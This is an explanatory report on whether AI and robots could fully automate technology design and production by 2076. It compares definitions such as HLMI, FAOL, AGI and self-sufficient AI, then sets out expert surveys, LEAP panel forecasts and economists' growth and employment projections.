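# Full automation of technology design and production within fifty years

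## What would it mean to automate a whole domain of human activity?

Full automation of technology design and production is a hypothetical state in which AI systems and robots invent, test, build and maintain new technologies without human labour at any stage. Machines have taken over single steps of this work for more than two centuries, from spinning thread to welding car bodies, and software now does a growing share of research and design. People still do the work that connects these steps. Economists, AI researchers and forecasters disagree about whether machines could take over the rest within about fifty years, by about 2076. They disagree partly because "full automation" has several meanings, some of which may be achieved long before others.

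### From tasks to domains

Economists who study automation usually split production into tasks rather than whole jobs. They consider tasks such as inspecting a weld or choosing the next experiment, and ask who or what does each one. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025), a handbook chapter on this approach, uses the example of a smartphone. The tasks include designing the phone, making its chip, battery, camera and screen, putting the parts together, checking the quality, and shipping, advertising and selling the phone. A firm can choose among different kinds of workers and machines for each task. Robots, craft workers, unskilled workers and people with computerised equipment can all assemble phones, for example. In this framework, automation means that equipment or software takes over a task that people used to do.

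The usual list of tasks comes from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,016 occupations and 18,796 tasks in it, or about 18.5 tasks per occupation.

Estimates of how much work can be automated depend heavily on whether they assess whole occupations or the tasks within them. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) gives a well-known example. Frey and Osborne had experts score 702 US occupations as wholes and put 47% of them at high risk of computerisation. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn assessed the tasks within occupations instead, and found a high-risk share of between 9% and 14% across OECD countries. Both estimates predate current AI and are no guide to what it can do. The gap between them is still instructive, because an occupation that looks automatable as a whole usually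 includes a few tasks that the machines of its time cannot do.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) gives a formula for the chance that a job is fully automated. If machines do a share β of all tasks, and the hard tasks are scattered at random, the chance that machines do all τ core tasks of a job is β^τ. For a job with 18.5 core tasks, that chance is about 14% when β is 90%, 39% when β is 95%, and 83% when β is 99%. A domain has many more tasks than a job. If the chain from mine to finished product had a thousand distinct tasks, β would have to be about 99.93% for a 50% chance that the chain needed no people.

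These figures probably overstate the difficulty. A job with one hard task, such as awkward manual work, tends to have several, and O*NET lists minor duties along with core ones. It is also somewhat unclear what a figure like 95% measures. Most researchers would like to weight tasks by the time they take, but *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) finds that they lack the data and use proxies instead. A repair that takes a technician one hour a month makes up a tiny share of the work, whether measured by time or by number of tasks, but the production line may stop without it.

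Automating most of a domain can have the opposite effect on workers from automating all of it. Growiec (2021) showed in *Automation, Partial and Full* that when machines take over some steps of a complex task, demand for human work in the remaining steps rises, but when they take over every step, demand for human work falls. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was describing partial automation when he said in May 2026 that if AI did 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Gans discusses that remark in *The Last Ten Per Cent* and warns against treating a job as a checklist from which tasks exposed to AI can be crossed off, because removing them changes the rest of the job. For the same reason, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) argue in *O-Ring Automation* that indices averaging the exposure of separate tasks overstate how many workers AI will displace when the tasks depend on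 one another.

The list of tasks in a domain also changes over time. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) argue in *Automation and New Tasks* that innovation keeps creating work in which people have the advantage, and that this has offset part of the displacement caused by automation. Fully automating a domain therefore requires machines that can handle maintenance, surprises, and any new tasks the changed process creates, as well as today's tasks.

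### Feasible, affordable, in use

A claim that machines can do a task may refer to technical feasibility, cost-competitiveness or adoption. Automation is technically feasible if a machine can do the task to the required standard, whatever the cost. It is cost-competitive if the machine does so for no more than a human worker would cost. It is adopted when firms or institutions use the machine.

Li and colleagues compared what computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, could automate with what would be worth the cost. They identified 420 tasks in 263 occupations that involve visual judgement, surveyed workers and experts on how accurate each task has to be, and estimated what that accuracy would cost. A fairly accurate system is often cheap, while the last few points of accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more. A firm that minimises its costs will therefore often buy the fairly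 accurate system and keep people for the cases it cannot settle, even where full automation is possible. For firms acting alone, about 11% of the pay attached to these tasks was worth automating. The share rises sharply when one supplier can spread the development cost over the whole economy. Li and colleagues expect partial automation to last for many tasks, but that depends on how steeply costs continue to rise with accuracy, and they also expect firms to be able to afford more automation as costs fall.

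Adoption lags further behind. In March 2026 Anthropic compared the tasks that language models could in theory speed up with those people used its own model, Claude, for at work. In computer and mathematical occupations, the theoretical figure was 94% of tasks and the observed figure was 33%. The theoretical figure is based on ratings from early 2023 of whether a language model, alone or with extra software, could at least double the speed of a task, so it does not mean that AI could do 94% of the work unaided. The observed figure covers only Claude, and gives half weight to uses in which the model only assists. Even so, adoption clearly explains some of the gap. For example, the raters scored authorising drug refills for pharmacies as fully exposed, but Anthropic had not seen Claude doing it. Anthropic suggests that the reasons for such gaps include legal limits, software requirements and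 human checks.

A filmed demonstration of a robot doing a task may not establish that automating it is feasible. Rivière and Denain, of the research group Epoch AI, point out that robots can fail in ordinary use at tasks that look solved in a demonstration. They find that robots that navigate, such as food-delivery robots, are in commercial service, but robots for most industrial and household tasks are not yet.

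"Full automation of chip-making by 2076" might mean that someone could build a chip factory that runs without workers, that such a factory would be profitable, or that the world's chips come from such factories. The first could be true even if nearly every chip factory still employed people.

### HLMI, FAOL and AGI

The largest surveys of AI researchers use two terms for the end point of automation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and full automation of labour (FAOL) as the point when people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions include physical work, such as surgery and truck driving, but exclude aspects of work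 in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

Survey respondents were asked to judge feasibility, not adoption. But high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) both require machines to do the work "more cheaply" than people, so they depend on cost as well as technical ability. The two also mean nearly the same thing, since an occupation is a set of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Yet respondents' forecasts for the two were more than sixty years apart.

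Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition, and most definitions do not require physical work. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That can include physical work, but a system could meet the definition while humans remained better at a large share of work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI is a commercial system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Such a system could leave a tenth of all desk work to people and cost more than they do. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5*, a 2026 essay on automating industry, defines AGI as a system that can do essentially all remote work.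 It argues that such a system could probably learn to run robots too, because people already operate cranes, drones and surgical instruments from a distance. This is a separate prediction about what AGI would lead to, and a forecast of AGI does not necessarily include it.

### Self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, finds the term AGI too vague to forecast. In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she proposed a self-sufficient AI population as another milestone. She means a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots behind them, that could go on copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AIs would have to repair buildings and power lines to keep running, and to grow they would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips, and build data centres and power stations.

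This definition requires AI systems to do the work, not just be capable of it. If AI systems could run power plants but people still ran them, the AIs might not survive if the people disappeared. Cotra considers this requirement an advantage, because she expects companies to automate the chain soon after they can. She also foresees an ambiguous period in which a few people still work in parts of the chain and nobody knows how replaceable they are.

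Cotra defines her weaker versions by how many people a given AI population still needs and whether those people need expertise. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, she describes an AI population that gets by with a thousand unskilled workers, who wear cameras and earpieces and do what the AI tells them. Lee thinks the number would be far higher, possibly tens of millions, though he agrees that such a society would become possible well before robots could do everything. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AI running. The two disagree widely about when the number of people needed could reach zero.

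A later post in Planned Obsolescence adds a scale for any sector, based on how output would change if the people left. In farming and every other major sector, output would currently fall to zero. Cotra defines adequacy as the point at which machines can produce anything at all by themselves, however slowly. Parity is reached when removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people, and supremacy when removing the people would raise output. Her example of supremacy is chess, where a human partner adds nothing to a modern program. Supremacy in AI production, from mines to data centres, is a much stronger condition than self-sufficiency, because an AI population could sustain itself with slow and wasteful factories that would run better with human help.

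| Term | Physical work | Cost condition | Must the machines be in place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI and FAOL (Grace and colleagues) | Yes | Cheaper than workers | No |
| AGI (OpenAI) | Not excluded, but "most" work is enough | None | No |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | No | At most five times the cost of workers | On sale, not necessarily in use |
| AGI (*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5*) | No, remote work only | None | No |
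| Self-sufficient AI (Cotra) | Yes, all that the AIs' upkeep and growth need | None | Yes |
| Supremacy in AI production (Cotra) | Yes | People cost more than they add | Yes |

### One chip from end to end

Making a new chip for data centres begins at a desk. Engineers choose a research question, such as whether a different memory layout could save energy, then write a specification, describe the circuit in code, simulate it and lay it out. None of these steps requires physical work, so replacing the engineers would require AI that can complete remote work from start to finish, including noticing when the original question was a poor one.

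Prototyping a chip involves manual work. After a fab makes a small batch, engineers mount the chips on boards, attach probes and look for faults. Automatic testers already take most of the electrical measurements, but people interpret odd results and decide which failures matter. A laboratory without people would need robots to do the bench work and an AI that can diagnose a fault nobody has seen before.

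Approval is a different sort of obstacle. The fab needs building and environmental permits, and a carmaker will want to qualify the chip before fitting it. An AI might well be able to assess the documents, but the law requires an accountable person to sign the permits, and only a change in law or custom would remove that requirement. This arguably falls under the survey's exception for work where being human is the point, in which case FAOL could arrive while people still staff every permit office.

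*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5* estimates the labour involved in production by imagining an economy that makes only robots, chips, energy and the industry behind them, with no waiters, teachers or doctors. Of the work that people would do in such an economy, more than half is either unnecessary or can be done remotely from a desk, 6% is operating vehicles and machines, 8% is reading instruments and judging by eye, and 33% needs movement and manual skill. The categories are the essay's own, but they show where people work in the production chain.

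In mining, driverless haul trucks are increasingly common, and an AI with enough sensors could plausibly take over other vehicles. Lee objects that if a mine in Chile occasionally needs a person for the last one per cent of the work, there has to be a person at that mine. Refining relies more on people who watch gauges and keep records, and fixed sensors that report to an AI could do much of that work.

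Factory construction already relies on excavators, concrete pumps and prefabricated steel, but people still lay and join buried pipe, tie reinforcing bars, and catch, align and bolt hanging beams. No robot on the market does all this. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5* considers building such machines ordinary engineering once an AI can control them, but bases this on a general look at the work, not a task-by-task assessment. Fitting out the building is harder, especially in a fab, where workers run power, pipes and ducts to densely packed equipment and connect it.

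Lee expects that fabs have already automated most of their routine manufacturing, and that people remain largely because machines need fixing. Some of those people have tacit knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which setting keeps a particular machine from going wrong. To replace them, AI systems would have to be trained on that knowledge or be able to rediscover it by trial and error.

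The chip, the fab and the mine all need maintenance and repair for as long as they run. Installation, maintenance and repair make up about 6% of the labour in the imagined economy. Breakdowns are irregular, and the faulty part may sit behind a panel where a technician works by touch. To automate this work, a machine has to reach the fault, identify what has failed and replace it. Alternatively, engineers can redesign the equipment so that a robot can pull out a whole module and repair it on a bench.

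Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation between Cotra and Lee, objected that the supply chain has no obvious boundary. Every robot that replaces a worker has its own suppliers. Many machines, for instance, contain wire harnesses, which are bundles of cable that people still route almost entirely by hand because automated equipment handles floppy parts poorly. A fab with no workers inside still depends on human labour elsewhere if it buys hand-made harnesses.

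### Labour and decisions

A production chain may run without human labour while people still decide what it makes. For example, a government or the owners of a company could order a cheaper battery, and machines would do everything from the first experiment to the last repair. The reverse is also possible. Lee describes a society in which one AI model makes all the high-level decisions and people with earpieces carry them out.

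One can distinguish labour from decision-making by adapting Cotra's test and asking what changes when a person leaves. The person was supplying labour if output stops, slows or gets worse, and deciding what to make if the factory runs just as well but makes something else. By this test, an engineer who reviews an AI's designs and catches errors is supplying labour, so a design process that depends on the engineer is only partly automated.

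Cotra's strongest milestone, supremacy in production, leaves the choice of goals open. People would be useless for achieving any goal that could be explained to an alien and judged by it, such as sending something into space or mining ore. Making a chip that uses half the power is such a goal. Making a phone that people enjoy using fits the description less well, because however much the factory improves, customers still have to report whether they enjoy the phone. Few people would call those customers workers, though.

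## How likely do experts think full automation is within fifty years?

None of the main expert surveys directly covers the chance that machines will design and make technology without human labour by 2076, but they do cover related events. Projected forward to 2076, the latest answers give a chance of roughly one in three that machines could do every occupation, two in three that AI could do nearly all desk work, and at most about four in five that machines could do every task. These estimates are about what machines could do, and forecasts of the effect on the economy are much more cautious. Even assuming very fast progress in AI, the median economist expects 55% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with about 62% now.

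### AI researchers, 2016 to 2023

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2023 it tried to reach everyone who had published in the previous year at six leading venues for AI research. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 2,778 replies from 18,459 working email addresses, a response rate of 15%. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, from two of the same venues. No respondent saw every question. In the 2023 survey, 1,714 people gave forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which concerns every task, and another 774 gave forecasts for full automation of labor (FAOL), which concerns every occupation.

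Half of each group named the years by which they thought the event was 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half estimated the probability that it would happen within fixed periods, which for HLMI were 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. A result such as "50% by 2047" is therefore a point on an average curve, and many individual answers were much earlier or later.

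Respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. For full automation of labor (FAOL), the corresponding dates were 2136, 2164 and 2116. The 2023 respondents also gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037.

A formula converts these dates into rough probabilities for 2076. It assumes that the event, if it has not happened yet, is equally likely to happen in any given year. If the 50% date is m years after the survey, the chance that the event happens within t years is 1 − 2^(−t/m). The survey was in 2023, so t is 53. The formula gives 33% for FAOL, where m is 93, and 78% for HLMI, where m is 24. Although it uses only the 50% dates, it also comes within one percentage point of the survey's 10% figures, so the early part of the curve seems to have about the right shape.

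The FAOL figure is fairly reliable because 2076 falls between the survey's 10% and 50% dates. The HLMI figure is extrapolated past the survey's 50% date and is probably too high, because some respondents expect HLMI very late or doubt it will ever come, and their answers flatten the later part of the average curve.

For HLMI, the same formula gives 60% from the 2016 survey and 63% from the 2022 survey. For FAOL, it gives 29% and 23%. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date for FAOL moved 48 years closer, but the implied chance by 2076 rose by only about ten percentage points. Much of the movement in the 50% dates was after 2100, where a small change in probability shifts the date by decades.

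The longest fixed period in the HLMI question was 40 years, which ends in 2063, thirteen years before 2076. On average, respondents given fixed periods put the chance of HLMI at 50% after 34 years, in 2057, and those asked to name years put it at 50% after 17 years, in 2040. The formula gives a 66% chance by 2076 for the fixed-period answers and 88% for the named-year answers. In both formats, researchers asked about tasks considered full automation likely within fifty years, while those asked about occupations considered it unlikely, although the two events are nearly the same. The wording of the questions may account for much of this difference.

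The 2023 survey also covered 39 tasks. Respondents gave all but six at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. A task counted as feasible if a leading laboratory that chose to build a system for it could do so in less than a year. Respondents expected folding laundry to be feasible soon, but the six exceptions included installing the wiring in a house, and tasks like that matter most for factories and power plants.

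AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely technological improvement was to speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, after HLMI. The median answers were 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. Someone who gave those answers and expected HLMI in 2047 would therefore have considered such a speed-up likely by 2077. Respondents also assessed the argument that feedback from AI doing nearly all research would cause a tenfold speed-up in less than five years; 29% thought the argument was likely to be right and 47% thought it was unlikely to be.

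Most other forecasts of broadly human-level AI give earlier dates than the survey's forecast for FAOL. Grace and colleagues list a median of 2043 from Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, and a median of 2031 from users of the forecasting site Metaculus in 2025, down from 2039 two years earlier. Forecasts from explicit models vary far more, with medians from 2052 to beyond the year 3000, depending on whether the model extrapolates from computing power, brain emulation or the historical rate of new ideas.

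Grace and colleagues published their article in October 2025, but the survey answers in it date from October 2023. The forecast date for HLMI had moved by thirteen years in the fourteen months before the survey, so the answers are weak evidence of what AI researchers think now.

### The LEAP panel in 2026

More recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute set up in 2025. The institute surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel includes more than 330 computer scientists, AI industry experts, economists and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Because the same people answer repeatedly, changes in the results are more likely to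 reflect changes of mind than changes in who replied.

In LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They also gave the year in which they would expect this to happen, if it did. For this question, the institute used its own definition of AGI, which is based on desk work.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100. If it happens, the median expert forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median probability was also 80%, and their median year was 2047.

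Multiplying the two parts, 80% and 75%, gives an overall probability of 60% by 2065. The remaining quarter of the conditional forecast lies between 2065 and 2100. If it is spread evenly over those 35 years, just under a third of it falls before 2076, which raises the conditional probability to about 83% and the overall probability to about 66%. A different spread could give a figure anywhere from 60% to 80%.

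This calculation is approximate because it multiplies two medians that may come from different people. If panellists who think AGI very likely also expect it early, the median of the individual answers for 2076 would differ from the product of the medians. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about agreement among panellists, which could come some years after the system itself.

The larger problem is that the definition leaves out physical work. A system could meet it while the economy still needed every miner, electrician and maintenance technician, so 66% is closer to an upper limit than an estimate for the automation of all labour. That limit does not apply in the same way to a single domain, because a chip-making chain, for instance, could run without people before AI had matched lawyers and accountants.

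The panel's expectations rose over the previous nine months. The institute asked panellists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. In spring 2026 the experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The public's average barely changed.

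LEAP's fourth wave, in November and December 2025, was about AI research and the companies that do it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected AI to solve 33% of a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. The experts gave a 50% chance that at least three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth $10 billion or more by the end of 2032. They also expected the largest data centres to have a combined capacity of 92 gigawatts by 2030, about 2.6 times the 2024 figure.

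The same panellists expected little change in the share of beginners among new hires at large technology companies. About 7% of new hires at the top 15 companies had a year of experience or less, and the median expert forecast 7.8% for 2040. The total number of hires could still fall sharply, but the forecast implies that these companies will still be hiring people in 2040, including some beginners, only ten years before the median date for AGI.

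### What economists expect from rapid progress

An AI system may be able to do a job for years before it changes the economy. To separate capability from economic effects, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked five groups in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* how capable AI would be by the end of 2030 and what would happen to the US economy at each level of capability. The groups were 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026 and took eight hours on average.

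The respondents chose between three descriptions of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all five-day programming jobs, laboratories run partly on their own, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and autonomous researchers do years of work in months or days. A capability counts only if AI can do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today, but it doesn't have to be in use yet.

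The rapid scenario comes closer than any other question in these surveys to describing the machines that full automation would require. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the same study, describes AI that invents game-changing technologies by itself and robots that perform all tasks in autonomous factories. On average, economists gave this scenario a 14% chance of being the best match for 2030, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%. These figures overstate the chance of any particular detail, because a respondent could choose the rapid scenario as the closest of the three without expecting factories that need no workers. Even so, a chance of about one in seven within five years is high for people who mostly expect the economy to carry on much as before.

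Economists' median forecast for annual US growth was 2.5%, both up to 2030 and up to 2050. When they assumed the rapid scenario, their median forecast rose to 3.3% up to 2030 and 3.5% up to 2050. The US economy last grew that fast over a whole decade in the 1990s. In the same scenario, superforecasters expected 4.0% growth by 2050, and people from AI companies and policy institutes expected 5.3%.

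The US economy would be about 25% larger in 2050 with annual growth of 3.5% than with 2.5%. But one might expect an economy whose machines could do all its work to grow much faster than 3.5% a year. In a 2024 review cited by Karger and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu give roughly even odds of growth far above historical rates by 2100 if AI can broadly substitute for human labour.

The economists gave several reasons for expecting so little. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity after they were widely adopted, and some economists expect AI to spread just as unevenly because human labour will hold back some sectors. Others pointed to the years it takes to build power plants, data centres and robot factories, or to ageing populations, trade wars and political instability. Several noted that no developed economy has ever sustained growth of 10% or more. The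 fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh all this.

The forecasts for work are similar. In the rapid scenario, the share of American adults who are working or looking for work falls from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. Economists attribute about half of the fall by 2050, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. They are very unsure about the 2050 share, with an 80% range of 45.5% to 61%. Even at the bottom of that range, nearly half of adults would still be in the labour force twenty years after machines surpassed people at most tasks.

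However, employment could stay high even if design and production were fully automated. Most people once worked in agriculture and few do now, but the change did not cause mass unemployment. If factories, mines and laboratories needed no workers, people might still work as carers, teachers or performers. The economists do not expect human work to end by 2050, but their forecasts do not show how much of that work would be in making things.

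### Anthropic's staff and the American public

In August 2026 Anthropic asked the American public and its own employees largely the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of US adults and 91% of staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. These figures are shares of people who expect the event, so they are not directly comparable with the probabilities in the other surveys. For example, if everyone thought a discovery was 60% likely, everyone might answer yes.

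The difference is as wide when people consider their own jobs. Sacher and colleagues found that 5% of American workers think AI could take over at least 80% of their current work by 2030, compared with more than half of Anthropic's staff. According to a Korean-language summary by Park (2026), *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, the average American worker expects that by 2030 AI will be able to do tasks that take up 28% of their working time, while the average Anthropic employee expects 75%.

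Anthropic's employees see new models early and use them every day, so they may well notice progress before others do. They also chose to work for a company that expects transformative AI, and most of them do desk work of a kind that AI already does well. An engineer at Anthropic and a plumber could both be right about their own jobs. The public sample had 10,980 people, compared with 1,334 employees. Anthropic weighted the public sample to match the adult population, but it came from an online panel that people join voluntarily. Anthropic also left out "don't know" answers, which made up between 12% and 21% of the public's responses to each question.

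Anthropic also used its own economic model to calculate the growth in 2030 implied by each person's answers. The median was 5.4% for US adults and 17.1% for employees. A second public sample in September gave a similar figure for the public, 5.6%.

Anthropic's model derived these growth figures from people's expectations about AI. In the study by Karger and colleagues, members of the public forecast growth directly, and their median for the years up to 2030 was 2.4%. The samples, dates and exact periods differ, but those differences can hardly explain why the model's figure is more than twice as high. People who expect AI to take over a quarter of their work probably don't connect this with the growth that the model derives from it. Either the model leaves out obstacles that people have in mind, or people have not thought through what their expectations about AI imply.

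### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects the automation of desk work to begin in earnest much sooner than the LEAP panel does. Its first milestone is an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

The group's simplest method extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In mid-2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's three forecasters, estimated that they worked at twice their unaided speed, a gain of 1. He also estimated that this gain doubles every five months and that an automated coder corresponds to 20 times the unaided speed, a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in spring 2028. The result depends heavily on the starting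 figure, and much of the evidence for that figure comes from employees' estimates of their own productivity, which the forecasters consider biased upwards.

Another of the three gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The group's model had produced 70% and nearly 90%, but he thought those figures were overconfident and lowered them. All the group's forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, so a forecast of what will actually happen should be later.

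Building an automated coder is also far short of running a chip factory without workers. The group forecasts a later milestone too, when AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but this still covers only desk work. Its model leaves out the automation of chip design and manufacture, so the forecasters adjust for that by judgement. They expect this automation to shorten the later stages, because AI that improves its own hardware could progress faster.

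### The forecasts side by side

The chances for 2076 in the last column are rough calculations from the published answers, by the methods described above.

| Who made the forecast | Event | Published answer | Rough chance by 2076 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 (Grace and colleagues) | HLMI | 50% by 2061 | 60% |
| AI researchers, 2022 | HLMI | 50% by 2060 | 63% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | HLMI | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | 78%, probably too high |
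| AI researchers, 2016 | FAOL | 50% by 2136 | 29% |
| AI researchers, 2022 | FAOL | 50% by 2164 | 23% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | FAOL | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 | 33% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Most panellists agree that AGI exists (desk work only) | 80% before 2100; if so, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065 | 66% |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, 50% by 2047 | Between 40% and 80% |
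| Economists, superforecasters and the public, 2025–26 (Karger and colleagues) | Rapid scenario is the best match for 2030 | 14%, 12.6% and 18.1% | Not asked |
| US adults and Anthropic staff, 2026 (Sacher and colleagues) | AI can make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% and 91% of respondents expect it | Not asked |
| One forecaster at the AI Futures Project, 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | Not asked |

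### Capability or economic effect

People can disagree about full automation because they expect AI to have different capabilities, or because they expect the same capabilities to have different effects. The economist Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and differ over whether highly capable AI will arrive. Karger and colleagues tested this by measuring how much each source contributed to the variation in experts' long-run forecasts, but found that most of it came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. They also found more disagreement within each group of experts than between groups, so knowing that someone is an economist or works at an AI company reveals fairly little about their forecast.

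Anthropic's survey seems to support Cunningham. Anthropic's staff and the public have similar views of what AI can do now, and in both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, to about the same degree. The groups differ in how capable they expect AI to become and how much time they think it saves. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff and 26% of the public say it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less.

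Two differences between the studies help reconcile their results. Karger and colleagues studied variation among experts, while Anthropic compared its staff with the general public, two groups with very different experience of AI. Anthropic also used a single economic model for everyone, so two people who gave the same answers about AI always get the same growth rate, even if they disagree about how the economy works. Karger and colleagues let respondents forecast growth themselves, so their growth figures include that disagreement.

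The AI researchers disagree mainly about capability, because AI Impacts told them to ignore adoption. LEAP's experts and superforecasters usually arrive at similar numbers, but often for different reasons. For example, some forecasters regard data centre construction as a bubble, while others expect AI agents to raise companies' revenue without more staff. Where the two groups differed in the fourth wave, the experts tended to expect more progress. By the eighth wave, the superforecasters' median date for AGI was earlier than the experts', and they expected AI to manage eight-hour programming tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts' forecast.

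## How far can such forecasts be trusted?

Forecasts of full automation change so much with the wording of the question that they support only a very rough estimate of its probability by 2076. AI Impacts' 2023 survey alone yields anything from 10% to almost 80% for nearly the same event, depending on which question one picks and how one averages the answers. Past forecasts do little to narrow this range, since some well-known predictions about physical work gave dates that were far too early, and some recent ones about mathematics and programming gave dates that were too late.

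### Tasks and occupations

In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, AI researchers gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers all tasks, by 2047, and of full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers all occupations, by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so HLMI should come no earlier than FAOL, yet the researchers placed it 69 years earlier. AI Impacts randomly assigned people to one question or the other, so the two groups presumably held similar views, and the gap must come from the questions.

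AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists median answers that were inconsistent. Respondents who named years gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an even chance within 40 years, but gave the automation of AI research, a single occupation, an even chance only within 50. They gave full automation of labor (FAOL) an even chance within 90 years, but an occupation they had picked as one of the last to be automated an even chance only within 100. The answers were even less consistent among respondents who named probabilities, whose median for twenty years ahead was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL.

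Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. A former AI Impacts employee reviewed the possible explanations in *High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor* and found none completely satisfactory.

Only respondents to the HLMI question were told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Researchers who expect a war or a collapse might therefore give a later date for FAOL. But the disruption would have to be both likely and severe enough to delay FAOL by decades, and the FAOL group would have had to think of it unprompted, which the former employee doubts many did.

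Respondents may also have read "automatable" as "automated". "Full automation of labor" sounds like a description of an economy, and anyone who reads it that way will add time for firms to buy the machines. AI Impacts told both groups to "think feasibility, not adoption", though some people may have skimmed the instructions. Other answers from the FAOL group count against this explanation. In 2016 the median respondent who named years gave a 50% chance that truck driving would be automatable within 10 years and shop sales within 13.5. Those dates are bold even for feasibility, and it is hard to believe that respondents expected machines to have replaced every driver and shop assistant by then. They could have started thinking about adoption when they reached the last question, but the instructions had not changed.

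The order of the questions probably mattered more. The FAOL group first forecast when four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would become automatable, then named one they expected to be among the last to be automated. The HLMI group first made forecasts for four tasks from a list of 39. Only four tasks on that list are physical: folding laundry, assembling LEGO, running a race and wiring a house. If AI Impacts drew the tasks evenly at random, about 64% of the HLMI group saw no physical task, whereas everyone in the FAOL group had just considered truck driving and surgery. Respondents also expected surgeons and AI researchers to become automatable later than any of the 39 tasks. People who took the examples as typical would therefore have pictured work that was easier to automate when they forecast HLMI.

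The former employee's best guess is similarly that people picture a "task" as something narrow and well specified, while an occupation also includes vague responsibilities. If so, many HLMI forecasts are about software, and FAOL forecasts are the better guide to when mines and factories will be automated. Production may still be automated before the FAOL date, because FAOL also requires automating surgery and every other occupation outside the production chain. AI Impacts could test these explanations by asking the same people both questions, which it did not do in any of the three surveys.

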